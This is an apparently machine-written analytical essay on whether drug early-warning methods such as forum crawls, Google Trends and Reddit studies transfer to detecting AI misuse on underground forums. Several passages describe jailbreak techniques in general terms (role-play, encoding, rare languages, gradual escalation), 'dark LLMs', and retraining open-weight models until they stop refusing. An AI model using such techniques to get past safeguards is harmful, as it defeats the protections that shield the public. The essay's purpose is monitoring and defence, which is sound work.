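# Monitoring underground forums and marketplaces for emerging AI misuse: which early-warning methods for new drugs transfer

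## How early warning for new drugs works, and what an AI counterpart must detect

New psychoactive substances (NPS) are newly sold or misused drugs that the international drug conventions do not yet control. Health agencies track them through early warning systems, which are networks that collect, confirm and circulate reports of a new threat before harm is widespread. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also read forums where users compare experiences, web shops where sellers advertise and, later, Twitter. People who want to misuse artificial intelligence (AI) also meet on forums, where they trade chatbots advertised for crime and ways to bypass chatbot safeguards. Whether drug-monitoring methods can give early warning of this trade depends on how the drug system works and how much of its warning comes from the web.

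In "new psychoactive substance" (NPS), "new" refers more to legal status than to chemistry. The EMCDDA, the EU's drug monitoring centre (since 2024 the European Union Drugs Agency, EUDA), set out the EU definition in its 2019 operating guidelines. An NPS is a substance that neither the 1961 nor the 1971 United Nations drug convention covers, but that may pose risks similar to those of the substances they cover. Schifano (2020), in *Analyzing the Open/Deep Web to Better Understand the New/Novel Psychoactive Substances*, notes that a failed medicine or a substance from a forgotten patent can qualify once someone markets it as a recreational drug.

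### Why one ban leads to the next drug

A ban covers a molecule, or sometimes a family of molecules, and a chemist can often alter the molecule slightly and sell the result. EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) traces this cycle for HHC, a modified form of a compound in the cannabis plant that European countries first reported in 2022. HHC came under international control in December 2025, and sellers now offer HHC acetate and HHC-P in its place. The agency's dated list of new substances shows how small the alterations can be. On 2 October 2025, Sweden reported 2-allyl-delta-8-THC and Germany reported a carbonate version of it. Germany reported an acetate version on 19 December.

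The replacements have been deadlier among opioids. Nitazenes, a family of opioids, have largely displaced fentanyl derivatives in Europe since 2019. China banned nitazenes as a group in July 2025, and EUDA regards another family, the orphines, as a possible successor. Between June 2024 and January 2026, five EU countries reported 18 deaths with confirmed exposure to orphines.

Bans help slow the arrival of new substances. About 100 appeared each year in 2014 and 2015, and the EMCDDA attributed the later fall to about 50 partly to controls in Europe and in source countries such as China. Another 50 appeared in 2025, bringing the total that EUDA monitors to 1,050. The quantity of these drugs, however, has risen. EU police and customs reported a record 55 tonnes in 2024. Five substances made up almost 90% of that, so most of the substances monitored account for very little of the market.

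### From a seizure to a ban

The EU Early Warning System dates from 1997, when governments were reacting to the unexpected popularity of ecstasy. It links the EU drugs agency (EUDA) with the police agency Europol, the European Medicines Agency, the European Commission and 29 national systems. EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)* explains that the process usually starts when police or customs seize a substance. It can also start with a poisoning, a sample that a user hands in or a test purchase from an online market.

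A forensic or toxicology laboratory then identifies the substance. The national office that reports to the agency sends it the result and the analytical data. Other laboratories use the data in place of a reference standard, the pure sample they would normally compare their findings with, because a new drug often has none. The agency checks the report against the legal definition and the scientific literature, then issues a formal notification, the dated report that adds the substance to the system. From then on, laboratories across Europe can screen for it.

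Monitoring follows, and for most substances the process stops there. Under the rules in force from 2005 to 2018, countries notified 676 substances; the EMCDDA counts 23 that went on to a risk assessment and 18 that the EU then banned. Regulation 2023/1322 now sets the deadlines for the later steps. If the agency, the Commission or a majority of member states suspect a risk at EU level, the agency writes an initial report within five weeks of asking other EU bodies for their data. The Commission then has two weeks to request a risk assessment, and the agency has six weeks to deliver it. If the risks prove severe, the Commission can add the substance to the EU's legal definition of a drug.

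Three stimulants, 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC, recently went through this whole process. The agency sent its initial reports on 4 April 2025, the Commission asked for risk assessments on 15 April, and the agency delivered them six weeks later, on 27 May. The Commission adopted the ban in October. According to EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026), the ban took effect on 12 January 2026 and gave member states six months to change their laws.

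Nine months from first report to EU ban is quick for a procedure that involves so many bodies. The drugs were old. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025) dates 2-MMC and NEP on the European market to at least 2013 and 4-BMC to at least 2011, and most member states already had national controls. But the volume had grown. Of the 2,196 cases of 2-MMC reported since 2013, 1,902 were from 2022 to 2024. By the time of the ban, countries had also reported 63 deaths with confirmed exposure to NEP. A monitor that spotted these names on a forum in 2012 would have been early, but it would still have had to detect the rise ten years later.

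### Where the web comes in

Online forums are part of the official system but rank low in it. The EMCDDA's guidelines put them at the end of a list of national sources that begins with police laboratories, toxicologists and poison centres. The agency also built an open-source monitor, which draws on news media, Google Alerts and Twitter. It treats everything from this monitor as unofficial, even a notice from a government department, and asks the national office concerned to verify it.

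This caution is needed because a forum user can usually report only what was written on the packet. In 2025 sellers increasingly passed off NEP as a different stimulant, 3-MMC, and poisonings rose. In Germany that September, a seller offered cychlorphine, an orphine opioid, online as a relative of the tranquilliser alprazolam. An honest post about either product would have named the wrong drug. *Detecting a signal in the noise* (Young, Dubeau and Corazza, 2015) calls chemical analysis the only reliable way to know with certainty what is on the market, but acknowledges that it is expensive and that laboratories struggle with compounds they have no reference for.

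The reason to search the web anyway is that the other sources are slow or incomplete. Young and colleagues point out that by the time somebody has written a survey question, asked it and analysed the answers, the product may have changed its contents or disappeared. Laboratories can test only what somebody has seized, bought or swallowed. Schifano argues that official lists therefore understate the market. The EU list had just over 670 substances at the end of 2017, while NPS.Finder, a web crawler that Schifano's university coordinates, had found more than 4,200 by 2020. The two figures measure different things, since a name that enthusiasts discuss on a website may not correspond to a drug that anyone has.

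NPS.Finder came out of nearly two decades of such work. The EU-funded Psychonaut project began in 2002 by searching the web for drug sites and assessing what they offered. A second phase, the Psychonaut Web Mapping Project, looked for emerging trends across forums and shops in several countries, and Paolo Deluca and colleagues published its outcomes in 2012. ReDNet, which Ornella Corazza and colleagues described in 2013, focused more on getting information about new substances to health professionals and young people quickly. The same research group then adapted these methods for hidden drug markets, including in the CASSANDRA project. In the Netherlands, the Trimbos Institute, a mental health and addiction institute, has also collected information on new substances from forums, and *Online drug monitoring* (van der Gouwe, Blankers and van Laar, 2025) describes its experience.

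### What an AI counterpart would look for

Companies that make AI models train them to refuse certain requests and often add filters that block harmful questions or answers. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what these safeguards are meant to prevent. It may present the request as role-play, disguise it in a code or a rare language, or build up to it gradually over a long conversation. A monitor would see a post that contains the jailbreak's text or describes the technique.

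A misuse tool is software, a model or an access service offered for harmful use of AI. One kind is the dark LLM, a large language model or chatbot advertised for crime. It is often a mainstream model behind a new interface, so the buyer, like the buyer of a mislabelled pill, may not know what is in it. Another kind starts from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and run without its maker's supervision. Somebody retrains the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, then uploads the altered copy. A third kind is resold access, in which a seller offers accounts or keys, perhaps stolen, for an ordinary commercial model to people who could not or would not sign up themselves. A monitor that looked only for new technology would miss resold access, because the model is not new.

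Most of these tools appear on the open web as a listing, which is a seller's public offer with a product name, a description and usually a price. A listing or a shared jailbreak may attract endorsement, meaning public signs of user approval such as replies, ratings and reports of success. Confirmation requires a direct test of whether the item is what people say it is. Because even a confirmed tool may go unused, a monitor also needs an outcome record, which is evidence of use or harm gathered independently of the forum, such as toxicology results for a drug or an AI company's account logs for a jailbreak.

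Drug monitors rarely struggle to decide what counts as new, because the two UN drug conventions provide a list and a substance is either on it or not. No such list exists for AI misuse, so whoever runs the monitor has to decide whether a jailbreak with three words changed is a new one. That decision can change the count of "new threats" severalfold.

### Lead time, precision and recall

Three measures are enough to judge a monitor. Lead time is the time from the first online mention to the first independent record. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real threats. Recall is the share of real threats that raised an alert.

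Suppose a team watches drug forums for a year and raises 20 alerts. Laboratories later confirm 12 of them as new drugs. Over the same year the laboratories identify 30 new drugs in all, so the team missed 18. Precision is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and recall is 12 out of 30, or 40%. If a forum user first mentioned one of the drugs on 1 March and a laboratory first identified it on 10 May, the lead time is 70 days. If the laboratory had identified it before the first forum mention, the lead time would be negative.

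Each of these figures can overstate or understate the team's performance. Someone who already knows a drug's name can find the 1 March mention by searching old posts, but a monitor working that day would have had to pick it out from everything else people wrote. Precision is understated if one of the eight "false" alerts concerned a real drug that no police force had seized. Recall can be overstated because it excludes drugs that neither the team nor the laboratories found.

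A monitoring system's good record on one kind of threat is weak evidence that it will work on another. Young and colleagues searched the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian system that scans news worldwide, for reports on synthetic cannabinoids. Of 840 hits, 317 were irrelevant, and after they removed duplicates and general articles, only 177 described a specific event. In the United States, the news reports ran six to eight months behind calls to poison centres, judging by the shapes of the two curves. The same network had done far better with infectious disease, where it was the first to detect 324 of the 578 outbreaks that the World Health Organization verified between July 1998 and August 2001.

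### Six properties of a signal

How hard a threat is to detect depends largely on the kind of trace it leaves, and six properties of that trace matter most.

The first is a stable name. A molecule has a structural name that any chemist can write down, and the formal notification includes it. Street names are less consistent, and Young and colleagues needed 29 search phrases to cover a single family of drugs. A jailbreak has whatever name its author gave it, if any, and the seller of a dark LLM can put an old brand name on a different model overnight.

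New drugs can also be easier to detect than jailbreaks because they are sold to the public. Semi-synthetic cannabinoids such as HHC are on sale in vape shops, convenience stores and vending machines as well as online, partly because sellers present them as legal. Anyone who sells to strangers has to be findable, but someone who discovers a jailbreak doesn't need customers and can use it alone or share it in a closed chat group.

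How easily an invention can be copied determines how many traces it leaves, and where. The 48.5 tonnes of synthetic cathinones (the family of 2-MMC and NEP) that EU countries reported for 2024 came mostly from a few bulk imports from India, and every such shipment crosses a border where customs can open it. A jailbreak, by contrast, is text that can be copied for free. The copies may make it more visible to a monitor, but they also make the original harder to find.

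How long a threat lasts determines how long a monitor has to detect it. The drug 4-BMC has been around since at least 2011, faded after 2017 and came back in 2024, so even a slow system had several chances to catch it. A jailbreak may stop working within hours, because an AI company can change its model or filters at any time. An altered open-weight model, by contrast, stays unchanged on every computer that has a copy.

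Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak in minutes, whereas a drug sample needs a laboratory. But one attempt may not be enough to confirm a threat, because the same model can produce different answers to the same request. Somebody also has to judge whether an answer that sounds dangerous would really help a criminal. With a dark LLM, the tester may first have to pay the seller.

The last property is an independent record of outcomes. Drugs leave traces in the body, so toxicologists can find NEP in a blood sample whether or not the person ever visited a forum. This record has gaps. For 2-MMC, the European Commission lists one non-fatal poisoning with confirmed exposure and 40 poisonings with only suspected or probable exposure. The closest AI equivalent is the log of requests that a company keeps on its own servers, which outsiders normally cannot inspect. When somebody runs an open-weight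 model on a private machine, the model's maker has no log.

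## One crawl of forums, shops and Twitter: the CASSANDRA study

CASSANDRA was an EU-funded project on the online trade in new drugs. According to King's College London's *Computer Assisted Solutions for Studying the Availability aNd DistRibution*, the partners were King's, a research institute in Pisa and Waterford Institute of Technology in Ireland. They wanted to follow a substance from introduction through growth to decline, and to learn which users take it up first. In *Spotting the diffusion of New Psychoactive Substances over the Internet*, Del Vigna, Avvenuti and colleagues (2016) described the project's crawl of drug forums, web shops and Twitter, and argued that combining these sources helps to detect new substances promptly.

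### What the team collected

Bluelight and Drugs-Forum are discussion boards where people compare doses, effects and experiences. By following links from section to section, the team copied 3,535,378 Bluelight posts from October 1999 to February 2016 and 1,174,759 Drugs-Forum posts from January 2003 to December 2015. Together the forums had about 568,000 registered users, but a small minority wrote most of the posts on each. A sudden rise in talk about a drug may therefore reflect the enthusiasm of a few people.

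The shops came up in searches for "legal highs" or "smart drugs". The team chose ten and scraped their pages every week. Each shop offered between four and 78 substances. *Towards an Automated Analysis of the Online Supply Chain*, a summary of the project's first year, reports a total of more than 250 products, including those on the shops' social media pages.

The team collected about 14 million tweets between 16 March 2015 and 2 February 2016 through Twitter's Streaming API, which passes posts to outside software as people publish them. The software kept tweets that contained keywords taken from emerging substances the team already knew about, and it also followed the accounts of online shops. The crawler would have missed a drug that was not yet on the keyword list unless one of those shops advertised it or somebody mentioned it alongside a known one.

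### Counting words

The team's simplest method is normalised frequency, the number of times a term appears in a period divided by the total volume of discussion in that period. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts in January, 50 of which mention mephedrone, and 20,000 posts in June, 80 of which do. The raw count has risen by 60%, but the share has fallen from 0.5% to 0.4% because the forum grew faster than mentions of the drug. Dividing by the total also lets researchers compare Bluelight with a forum a third of its size.

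Del Vigna and colleagues plotted this share for mephedrone, a stimulant, and found spikes of similar shape at about the same time on both forums. On Drugs-Forum, discussion peaked in the first half of 2010 and was heaviest in the section on beta-ketones, the chemical family that includes mephedrone. An analyst who had never heard of the drug could have learned roughly what it was from the section where it was discussed. But mephedrone is an easy case. King notes that of the hundreds of new compounds then available, only mephedrone established itself strongly in the illicit market after a ban. The software also can't plot a drug until someone enters its name.

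The team looked for drug names that nobody had supplied by listing words that appeared on Drugs-Forum only after 2010. The word cloud included the stimulants α-PVP, pentedrone and naphyrone and the tranquilliser diclazepam. This part of the study comes closest to early warning, but it was done in hindsight. The archive ran to the end of 2015, so a drug had up to five years to become prominent. In its first week, the same drug would have been one unfamiliar word among misspellings, usernames and brand names. The authors do not report how many of the new words turned out to be drugs.

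The project's next paper, *Semi-supervised knowledge extraction for detection of drugs and their effects* (Del Vigna, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2016), dealt with part of this problem by introducing DAGON, a program that classifies a word by the text around it. DAGON first picks out terms that are much more common on drug forums than in writing on other subjects. It then takes a few known drugs and effects as examples, collects short passages around each mention, replaces the name with a nonsense string and trains a classifier on what remains. If most of the passages around an unfamiliar word look like passages about drugs, DAGON labels the word as a drug.

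On Bluelight, with only six examples to learn from, DAGON found 83.2% of the drugs and effects in the test, and 92.6% of its labels were right (its precision). That test contained only drugs and effects, and precision fell to 73.3% when the team added about 100 unrelated words. Using 20 examples and a stricter threshold raised it to 85.4%, with recall almost unchanged. Ten passages containing a word were enough for a precision of about 76%, so DAGON may be able to identify a substance before hundreds of people are discussing it.

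However, the names in the test came from a public drug-information site and a database of medicines, so the test measured how well DAGON recognises drug names, whether or not the drugs are new. When run over the full archives, DAGON reported 1,846 drugs on Bluelight and 1,857 on Drugs-Forum, including candesartan, a medicine for high blood pressure, and lymecycline, an antibiotic. Both count as correct answers, but a health agency looking for new recreational drugs would have to discard them.

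Co-occurrence analysis counts the words that appear in the same posts as a given name. The team drew a cloud of the words that accompanied "mephedrone" on Twitter and suggested that such clouds can point to similar substances, effects and market trends. This is a reasonable way to find leads, since an unknown word that keeps appearing next to a known drug is worth looking up, but it is weak evidence of what a drug does. When the team used co-occurrence to link drugs with effects, all ten of the most discussed substances on Bluelight were linked to both euphoria and anxiety, including dopamine, which the brain makes itself. A post by someone who takes a drug to calm their anxiety adds to the same count as a post by someone the drug made anxious.

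### Matching the three sources

The team first tried to connect forums and shops by comparing the links in forum posts with a long list of drug shops and with links from the monitored Twitter accounts. It found no overlap. The forums' rules forbid members from linking to shops.

Names worked better. Almost every substance on sale in the ten shops also came up on the forums, and the same substances appeared in Twitter advertising. Del Vigna and colleagues give figures for eleven of them, including these five:

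| Substance | Tweets | Bluelight posts | Drugs-Forum posts | Shops selling it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPV | 791 | 11,304 | 3,631 | 1 |
| Etizolam | 1,592 | 8,629 | 2,630 | 3 |
| 1P-LSD | 483 | 612 | 69 | 5 |
| AB-CHMINACA | 584 | 16 | 33 | 3 |
| Mexedrone | 39 | 113 | 14 | 6 |

AB-CHMINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid, appears in 584 tweets but only 49 forum posts. A team that read only the forums would have thought it obscure. The proportions are reversed for MDPV, a stimulant, which has nearly 19 forum posts for every tweet. Mexedrone was in more shops than any other drug in these rows but had the fewest tweets, so the number of sellers is weak evidence of how much people are discussing a drug.

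The figures do not show that AB-CHMINACA appeared on Twitter before it appeared on the forums. The tweets cover less than eleven months, whereas the forum posts go back as far as 1999, so older drugs have had much longer to accumulate posts there. A fair comparison would use the same months for both. The study also does not separate tweets by users from tweets by sellers, and some of the 584 may be advertisements from the shop accounts that the team chose to follow.

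The eleven substances also account for surprisingly few tweets: 6,971 out of about 14 million, or one in 2,000. Other monitored substances must make up some of the rest, and some keywords may have had other meanings and pulled in tweets unrelated to drugs. The paper gives no breakdown, so the amount of noise in the collection is unknown.

### Why the study cannot show early detection

Del Vigna and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence and new-word analysis are "a valid support for NPS detection". They showed that drugs on sale leave plenty of traces on forums, and that an analyst with the right software can find those traces in an archive. They did not show that the traces appear early enough to be useful. For each of the eleven drugs, they name the forum that mentioned it first (Bluelight for eight, Drugs-Forum for three), but they give no dates and do not compare first mentions with official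 reports, so the lead time cannot be calculated. They also did not run the system on new posts as they appeared, raise alerts and check how many were right. A data scientist still led the analysis, and the project summary lists automatic detection of unknown substances as future work.

A later Canadian study shows what measuring the errors involves. Fisher, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Detection of Drug-Related Harms on Social Media*, collected 40,393 tweets from 145 police and public health accounts over four months in 2021. Keyword filters cut these to 3,746. Three experts read those and marked 464 as relevant to drug harms. An off-the-shelf language model picked out 584 of the same tweets. It was right about 392, wrong about 192, and missed 72, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 84%.

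These numbers are useful, and producing them took three specialists and several thousand tweets. They slightly overstate the system's performance, because the misses exclude relevant tweets that the keyword filters had already discarded. The task was also easier than CASSANDRA's, because police officers and health officials write in fairly standard language. By the time they tweet about a drug, someone in authority already knows about it.

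### Getting the data now

Fisher and colleagues had a free academic licence to retrieve up to 10 million tweets a month. In February 2023 Twitter, now X, told researchers that free access would end. The Japan Times (2023) reported that by November researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) gives the price of the enterprise service as $42,000 a month.

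The cost has since fallen for a project of CASSANDRA's size. X used to sell monthly packages, including a basic one for $200 and a professional one for $5,000. According to heise online's *Usage-based instead of flat rate*, it then replaced these with charges based on use. In July 2026 X was charging half a cent for each post read, so 14 million tweets would cost $70,000. CASSANDRA collected about 1.3 million tweets a month, which is within the plan's monthly limit of 3 million posts and would cost roughly $6,600 a month. A funded project could pay that, but a doctoral student probably could not.

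Some researchers may not have to pay, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give access to their public data to researchers studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content. X was slow to comply. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024 and had three part-time employees to assess them. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over researcher access.

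In July 2026 the European Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free data and stop forbidding them to scrape. *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) sets a six-month deadline, which ends in January 2027. The board of national regulators that advised the Commission had judged the plan insufficient. Applicants do not have to live in the EU or belong to a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, which seems to rule out security vendors and AI companies.

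CASSANDRA did not use Reddit, but a team starting today probably would, because people discuss both drugs and jailbreaks there. In 2023 Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API and cut off Pushshift, an archive of posts that many academic studies had relied on. Small non-commercial projects could still collect new posts for free. The archive is harder to replace, because it often held posts that their authors later deleted, and a deleted post may be the first mention of a drug.

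The forums do not have to give researchers this access, because the duty applies only to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Bluelight and Drugs-Forum are far smaller. A new team would have to ask the forums for permission or scrape without it. It would also need a new list of shops, because five of the ten had British web addresses and the UK outlawed their trade in May 2016. Schifano warns that the ban may have moved sales to street dealers and hidden markets, where they are harder to track.

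The design can be repeated, though this would cost money and require different shops. Researchers still crawl the open web for information on drugs. In *Crawling into the unknown*, Deligianni et al. (2026) see such crawls as a complement to official early warning systems, but caution that their mostly English-language sources may be unrepresentative and cannot show how many people use a drug.

### What the methods need, and whether AI misuse supplies it

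All of CASSANDRA's methods assume distinctive names, open venues and discussion that lasts.

"Diclazepam" means only one thing, so its first appearance on a forum is informative. Other drug names can be less clear, since forum users often use nicknames, and "Spice" has referred to many different mixtures. A dark LLM with an invented brand name would suit the CASSANDRA software. An analyst could chart its share of discussion, see which AI models people mention alongside it and check whether sellers list it. A jailbreak that circulates without a name would not show up as a new word, because it consists of ordinary words in a new arrangement. To track it, a monitor would have to compare whole passages of text. DAGON judges an item by what surrounds it, which might help here, since people who share a jailbreak tend to say which model it works on and whether it still works. But the CASSANDRA papers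 report tests of this approach only on drugs and their effects.

The crawl's reliance on open venues is a bigger obstacle. Outsiders could read more than a decade of conversation on the drug forums, and shop owners wanted strangers to find their sites. A similar crawl should find sellers of misuse tools who advertise openly. But it would miss jailbreaks that people share only in closed groups, and an analyst who found nothing could not tell whether people were inactive or sharing privately.

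A weekly crawl is enough for shops, as it is for lasting discussion, if the product stays on sale for months. Even drugs did not always stay on sale that long. CASSANDRA researchers also took seven snapshots of 22 hidden markets over a year, and Schifano reports that 21% of the 256 new drugs they found, and 45% of the 808 sellers, appeared in only one snapshot. A jailbreak that stops working within days could appear and disappear between two weekly crawls. Catching such posts on X would require continuous collection, as CASSANDRA did with its tweets, and keywords broad enough to match a technique that does not yet have a name. Broad keywords return more posts, which is expensive at half a cent each.

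## Do forum mentions come before official detection?

CASSANDRA recorded which forum mentioned each drug first but did not compare those mentions with dates of official detection. Other studies have made that comparison for drugs and for malicious software (malware), and online mentions often came first, sometimes by years. It is harder to say how useful that head start would have been, because nearly all of these studies began with the names of drugs or malware that had already become important.

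### Drugs-Forum against the EU's notifications

In *Monitoring new psychoactive substances* (2019), Rhumorbarbe, Morelato and colleagues copied 84,678 discussion threads from Drugs-Forum, one of the two boards in the CASSANDRA crawl. For each of 15 substances that had gone through an EU risk assessment, they compared the date of the formal notification with the date of the first thread that named the drug in its title. Nine of the 15 appeared on the forum before the notification or at the same time.

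Forum users mentioned one of the nine, 4,4'-DMAR, three years before the official system detected it. They wrote that it was very difficult to obtain and had unpleasant effects, which may explain the delay.

Forum users were late to mention BZP, a stimulant that had been in the chemical literature since 1991. The forum did worst on the five synthetic cannabinoids on the list, which users discussed only briefly or not at all. Rhumorbarbe and colleagues suggest that users did not know what they were smoking. Sellers lace herbal mixtures with these drugs and rarely state the ingredients, so a smoker who fell ill could have posted a detailed warning without using the name the researchers were searching for.

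Drugs that dealers mix into other drugs create the same difficulty. In late summer 2022, clients of a Miami syringe service noticed that something in the opioid supply was knocking them out. Staff identified it as xylazine, a veterinary sedative, about six months later, in late winter or early spring. According to *Syringe services program staff and participant perspectives on changing drug consumption behaviors*, clients called it "tranq" and hardly ever used its chemical name, so a monitor searching for "xylazine" would have missed them. Medetomidine, another veterinary sedative, reached the illicit supply more recently, and *From Veterinary Medicine to Illicit Drug Supply* found only 26 posts or comments about it.

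The nine-out-of-15 result may slightly understate how often forum mentions came first. The team searched only thread titles, so a drug first mentioned in a reply would have seemed to appear later than it did.

### Google searches against the UN's records

Several of the same researchers then added a second online source, Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term. In *Analysis of Google Trends to monitor new psychoactive substance*, Batistic, Rhumorbarbe and colleagues (2021) looked up the year each of 48 drugs was first reported to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). UNODC began keeping these records in 2009 and entered older drugs under that year, so the team had to drop every drug dated 2009, which left 21.

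Ten of the 21 drugs appeared in Google Trends in an earlier year than in UNODC's records, eight in the same year and three later. The team reports a median lead of four years for the ten. However, four of them first appear in 2004, when Google's data begin, and may be false matches, because drug names are often short strings of letters with other meanings. Batistic and colleagues warn, for example, that someone searching for "AMT" could mean a drug or the Australian Maths Trust. Without the four doubtful cases, the median lead falls to two and a half years.

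Drugs-Forum did less well than in the earlier study. Fifteen of the 21 drugs appeared in all three sources. The forum mentioned five of these before UNODC did, three at the same time and seven later. The other six drugs, four of them synthetic cannabinoids, never appeared on the forum.

The two studies used different drugs and different official records. UNODC gives only the year, so a forum lead of ten months could count as a tie. The second study also covered only one section of the forum, which may be why it lists 4,4'-DMAR as absent, although the first study found it there three years early. A lead time from a single study deserves some caution, since even two teams with members in common disagreed about whether a drug was on the same forum.

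More importantly for early warning, Google Trends shows no data until searches pass a threshold that Google does not disclose. Like CASSANDRA's frequency charts, it also requires users to already know the name to search for.

### Reddit against toxicology results

Barenholtz, Krotulski and colleagues (2021) counted mentions of eight drugs on Reddit's drug forums and compared them with detections in toxicology results from US forensic investigations. These results are a record closer to harm than a notification or a UN report, which shows that a drug exists. The lead times below are based on the dates in Forensic Magazine's article *Study: Social Media Can Predict NPS Use, Trends*.

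| Drug | First Reddit mention | First toxicology detection | Lead time | Peak in detections, compared with peak in mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eutylone | February 2015 | May 2019 | 51 months | 2 months later |
| Carfentanil | February 2013 | October 2016 | 44 months | 4 months earlier |
| Flualprazolam | August 2015 | April 2018 | 32 months | 1 month earlier |
| U-47700 | November 2014 | October 2016 | 23 months | 11 months later |
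| Brorphine | February 2019 | July 2020 | 17 months | Not yet clear |
| N-ethylpentylone | April 2016 | August 2017 | 16 months | 5 months later |
| Isotonitazene | January 2019 | November 2019 | 10 months | 3 months later |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | September 2018 | June 2018 | −3 months | 7 months earlier |

Forum mentions came before official detection by a median of 20 months. At least one of the dates for N-ethylpentylone must be wrong, because the magazine reports that detections peaked in September 2016, almost a year before the date given for the first detection.

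The exception, 5F-MDMB-PICA, is a synthetic cannabinoid. *Online Forums Like Reddit Could Work as Drug Use Early Warning System* (Galoustian, 2022) reports the researchers' explanation that people know it by street names such as "K2" or "Spice". Rhumorbarbe and colleagues gave a similar reason for the cannabinoids missing from Drugs-Forum.

The long gaps between forum mentions and official detection are weaker evidence of early warning than they seem. Carfentanil was already a veterinary drug, so someone could have mentioned it in 2013 without knowing anyone who was taking it. Laboratories can also detect a drug late because they find only the drugs they test for. The researchers checked older laboratory data for earlier cases, but only where possible.

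Whether forum mentions come first can depend on which official record they are compared with. Reddit users mentioned N-ethylpentylone 16 months before the American laboratories found it, but UNODC first reported the drug in 2011, five years before the first Reddit mention. A US health agency might still have valued the Reddit posts as a sign that the drug was reaching Americans.

A rise in mentions is more useful to a monitor than a first mention, which may be one post that nobody answers. For five of the eight drugs, detections rose soon after mentions did. For carfentanil and flualprazolam, mentions peaked after detections, perhaps because people were reacting to earlier overdoses. Even where mentions came first, the usable warning was shorter than the table suggests. Mentions of eutylone peaked two months before detections, but an analyst needs at least another month or two of data to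 identify a peak. The researchers also used raw counts, so some of the growth in mentions may only reflect Reddit's growth.

### Live alerts and the nitazenes

The Reddit study was part of the National Drug Early Warning System (NDEWS), a US government-funded project that now monitors about 80 drug communities on Reddit and publishes alerts. These alerts are a better guide to live monitoring than a search of old posts, but the two from 2022 with available details show modest results. The eutylone alert (NDEWS, 2022) followed a September bulletin from a law-enforcement centre covering Washington and Baltimore, and reported that Reddit mentions agreed with the centre's laboratory data. It therefore confirmed a trend that the authorities had already described. Another alert (NDEWS, 2022) reported new discussion of metonitazene, a nitazene opioid, in September and October. Most of this discussion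 came from people who had discussed the drug before, so it was weak evidence that use was spreading.

In *Insights About Nitazene Use From Self-reported Experiences on Reddit*, Sompalle, Perrone and colleagues (2026) collected 31,638 mentions of nitazenes from January 2019 to October 2025, using 35 names and misspellings. The monthly average rose from 197 in 2019–2021 to 584 in 2022–2024, but the team did not adjust for Reddit's growth. It also had to change its collection method in April 2024, which affected how many mentions it could find.

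Drug Policy Facts' *Growth of Nitazenes in the US's Unregulated Drug Supply* quotes Zhu and colleagues, who found that US toxicology detections of nitazenes also increased sharply between 2019 and 2024. Sompalle and colleagues did not compare Reddit posts with toxicology detections month by month, so it remains unclear which rose first. They do report that nitazenes emerged in the United States in 2019 and that the number of Reddit posts began to climb about three years later, in February 2022. NDEWS (2025) issued a nitazene alert in November 2025 and lists only one earlier report on the subject, from April 2024.

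Social media can be useful even when discussion of a drug does not increase before deaths do. *Monitoring the opioid epidemic via social media discussions* (Smith, Lavertu and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit comments about opioids with overdose deaths recorded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). For synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, the two series matched best with no time shift, and their correlation was 0.89, or 0.59 after removing the long-term trend. But CDC figures take about six months to come out, while Reddit comments are available almost immediately. Adding one-month-old Reddit data to a forecast that used six-month-old CDC data reduced the average error by 14%. There was no significant improvement for heroin or for natural and semi-synthetic opioids.

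A forecast that fast would help a health department decide where to send naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Because the forecast has to be trained on years of death records, it would not help the department discover a new opioid.

### The drugs that nobody studied

All eight drugs in the Reddit study were already notorious for poisonings or deaths. The fifteen substances that Rhumorbarbe and colleagues studied had all reached an EU risk assessment, which few notified substances do. Researchers who look back for early mentions of drugs like these can measure recall (the share of harmful drugs that were mentioned early) but not precision (the share of mentioned drugs that turned out to be harmful).

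Suppose forum users mention 1,000 unfamiliar names in a year and ten of them become dangerous drugs. A monitor that raised an alert for every name would have perfect recall and, very likely, long lead times for all ten. It would also have prompted laboratories to investigate 990 names that never became dangerous drugs. A study of only the ten would exclude these false alarms and make the monitor look excellent.

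The proportion of false leads is unknown but could be high. Even if the names that the web crawler NPS.Finder had collected by 2020 included every substance the EU drugs agency now monitors, three in four of those names would match no substance detected in Europe.

Precision also depends on how long one waits before counting an alert as false. An alert about 4,4'-DMAR on the day of its first thread would have looked false for three years. Forum users discussed NM-2AI, a lesser-known stimulant, only briefly, and an analyst could not have told from an early thread which of the two drugs would later undergo an EU risk assessment.

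A fair test would start with drugs named online and follow them forward. *Identifying New/Emerging Psychoactive Substances at the Time of COVID-19* does the first half. It starts with 18 molecules found on the web and reports that 16 had Reddit threads and seven appeared on Twitter. Tracking all 18 through laboratory records for the next few years would show how many became real problems and how many did not, though the sample is small.

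### Malware names on hacker forums

Computer security offers a closer comparison with AI misuse, because malware is also software that people advertise, copy and discuss under invented names. In *You Might Have Known It Earlier*, Paladini, Ferro and colleagues (2024) compared 88 million posts from 34 English-language hacker forums with about 75,000 security reports and news articles, both covering January 2002 to April 2023. They used a language model to extract security terms, including the names of malware and attackers, then subtracted the date of each term's first forum post from the date of its first report.

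About 65% of the names appeared on a forum first, or 63% counting only names from a list of known malware and attackers. DarkComet, a program for controlling other people's computers, was on a forum in 2008, four years before it became known that the Syrian government was using it to spy on activists. Forum users discussed Agent Tesla, another such program, for three years before it appeared in security reports. But Angler, a kit for infecting computers, was in the reports from early 2014 and on the forums only from 2015.

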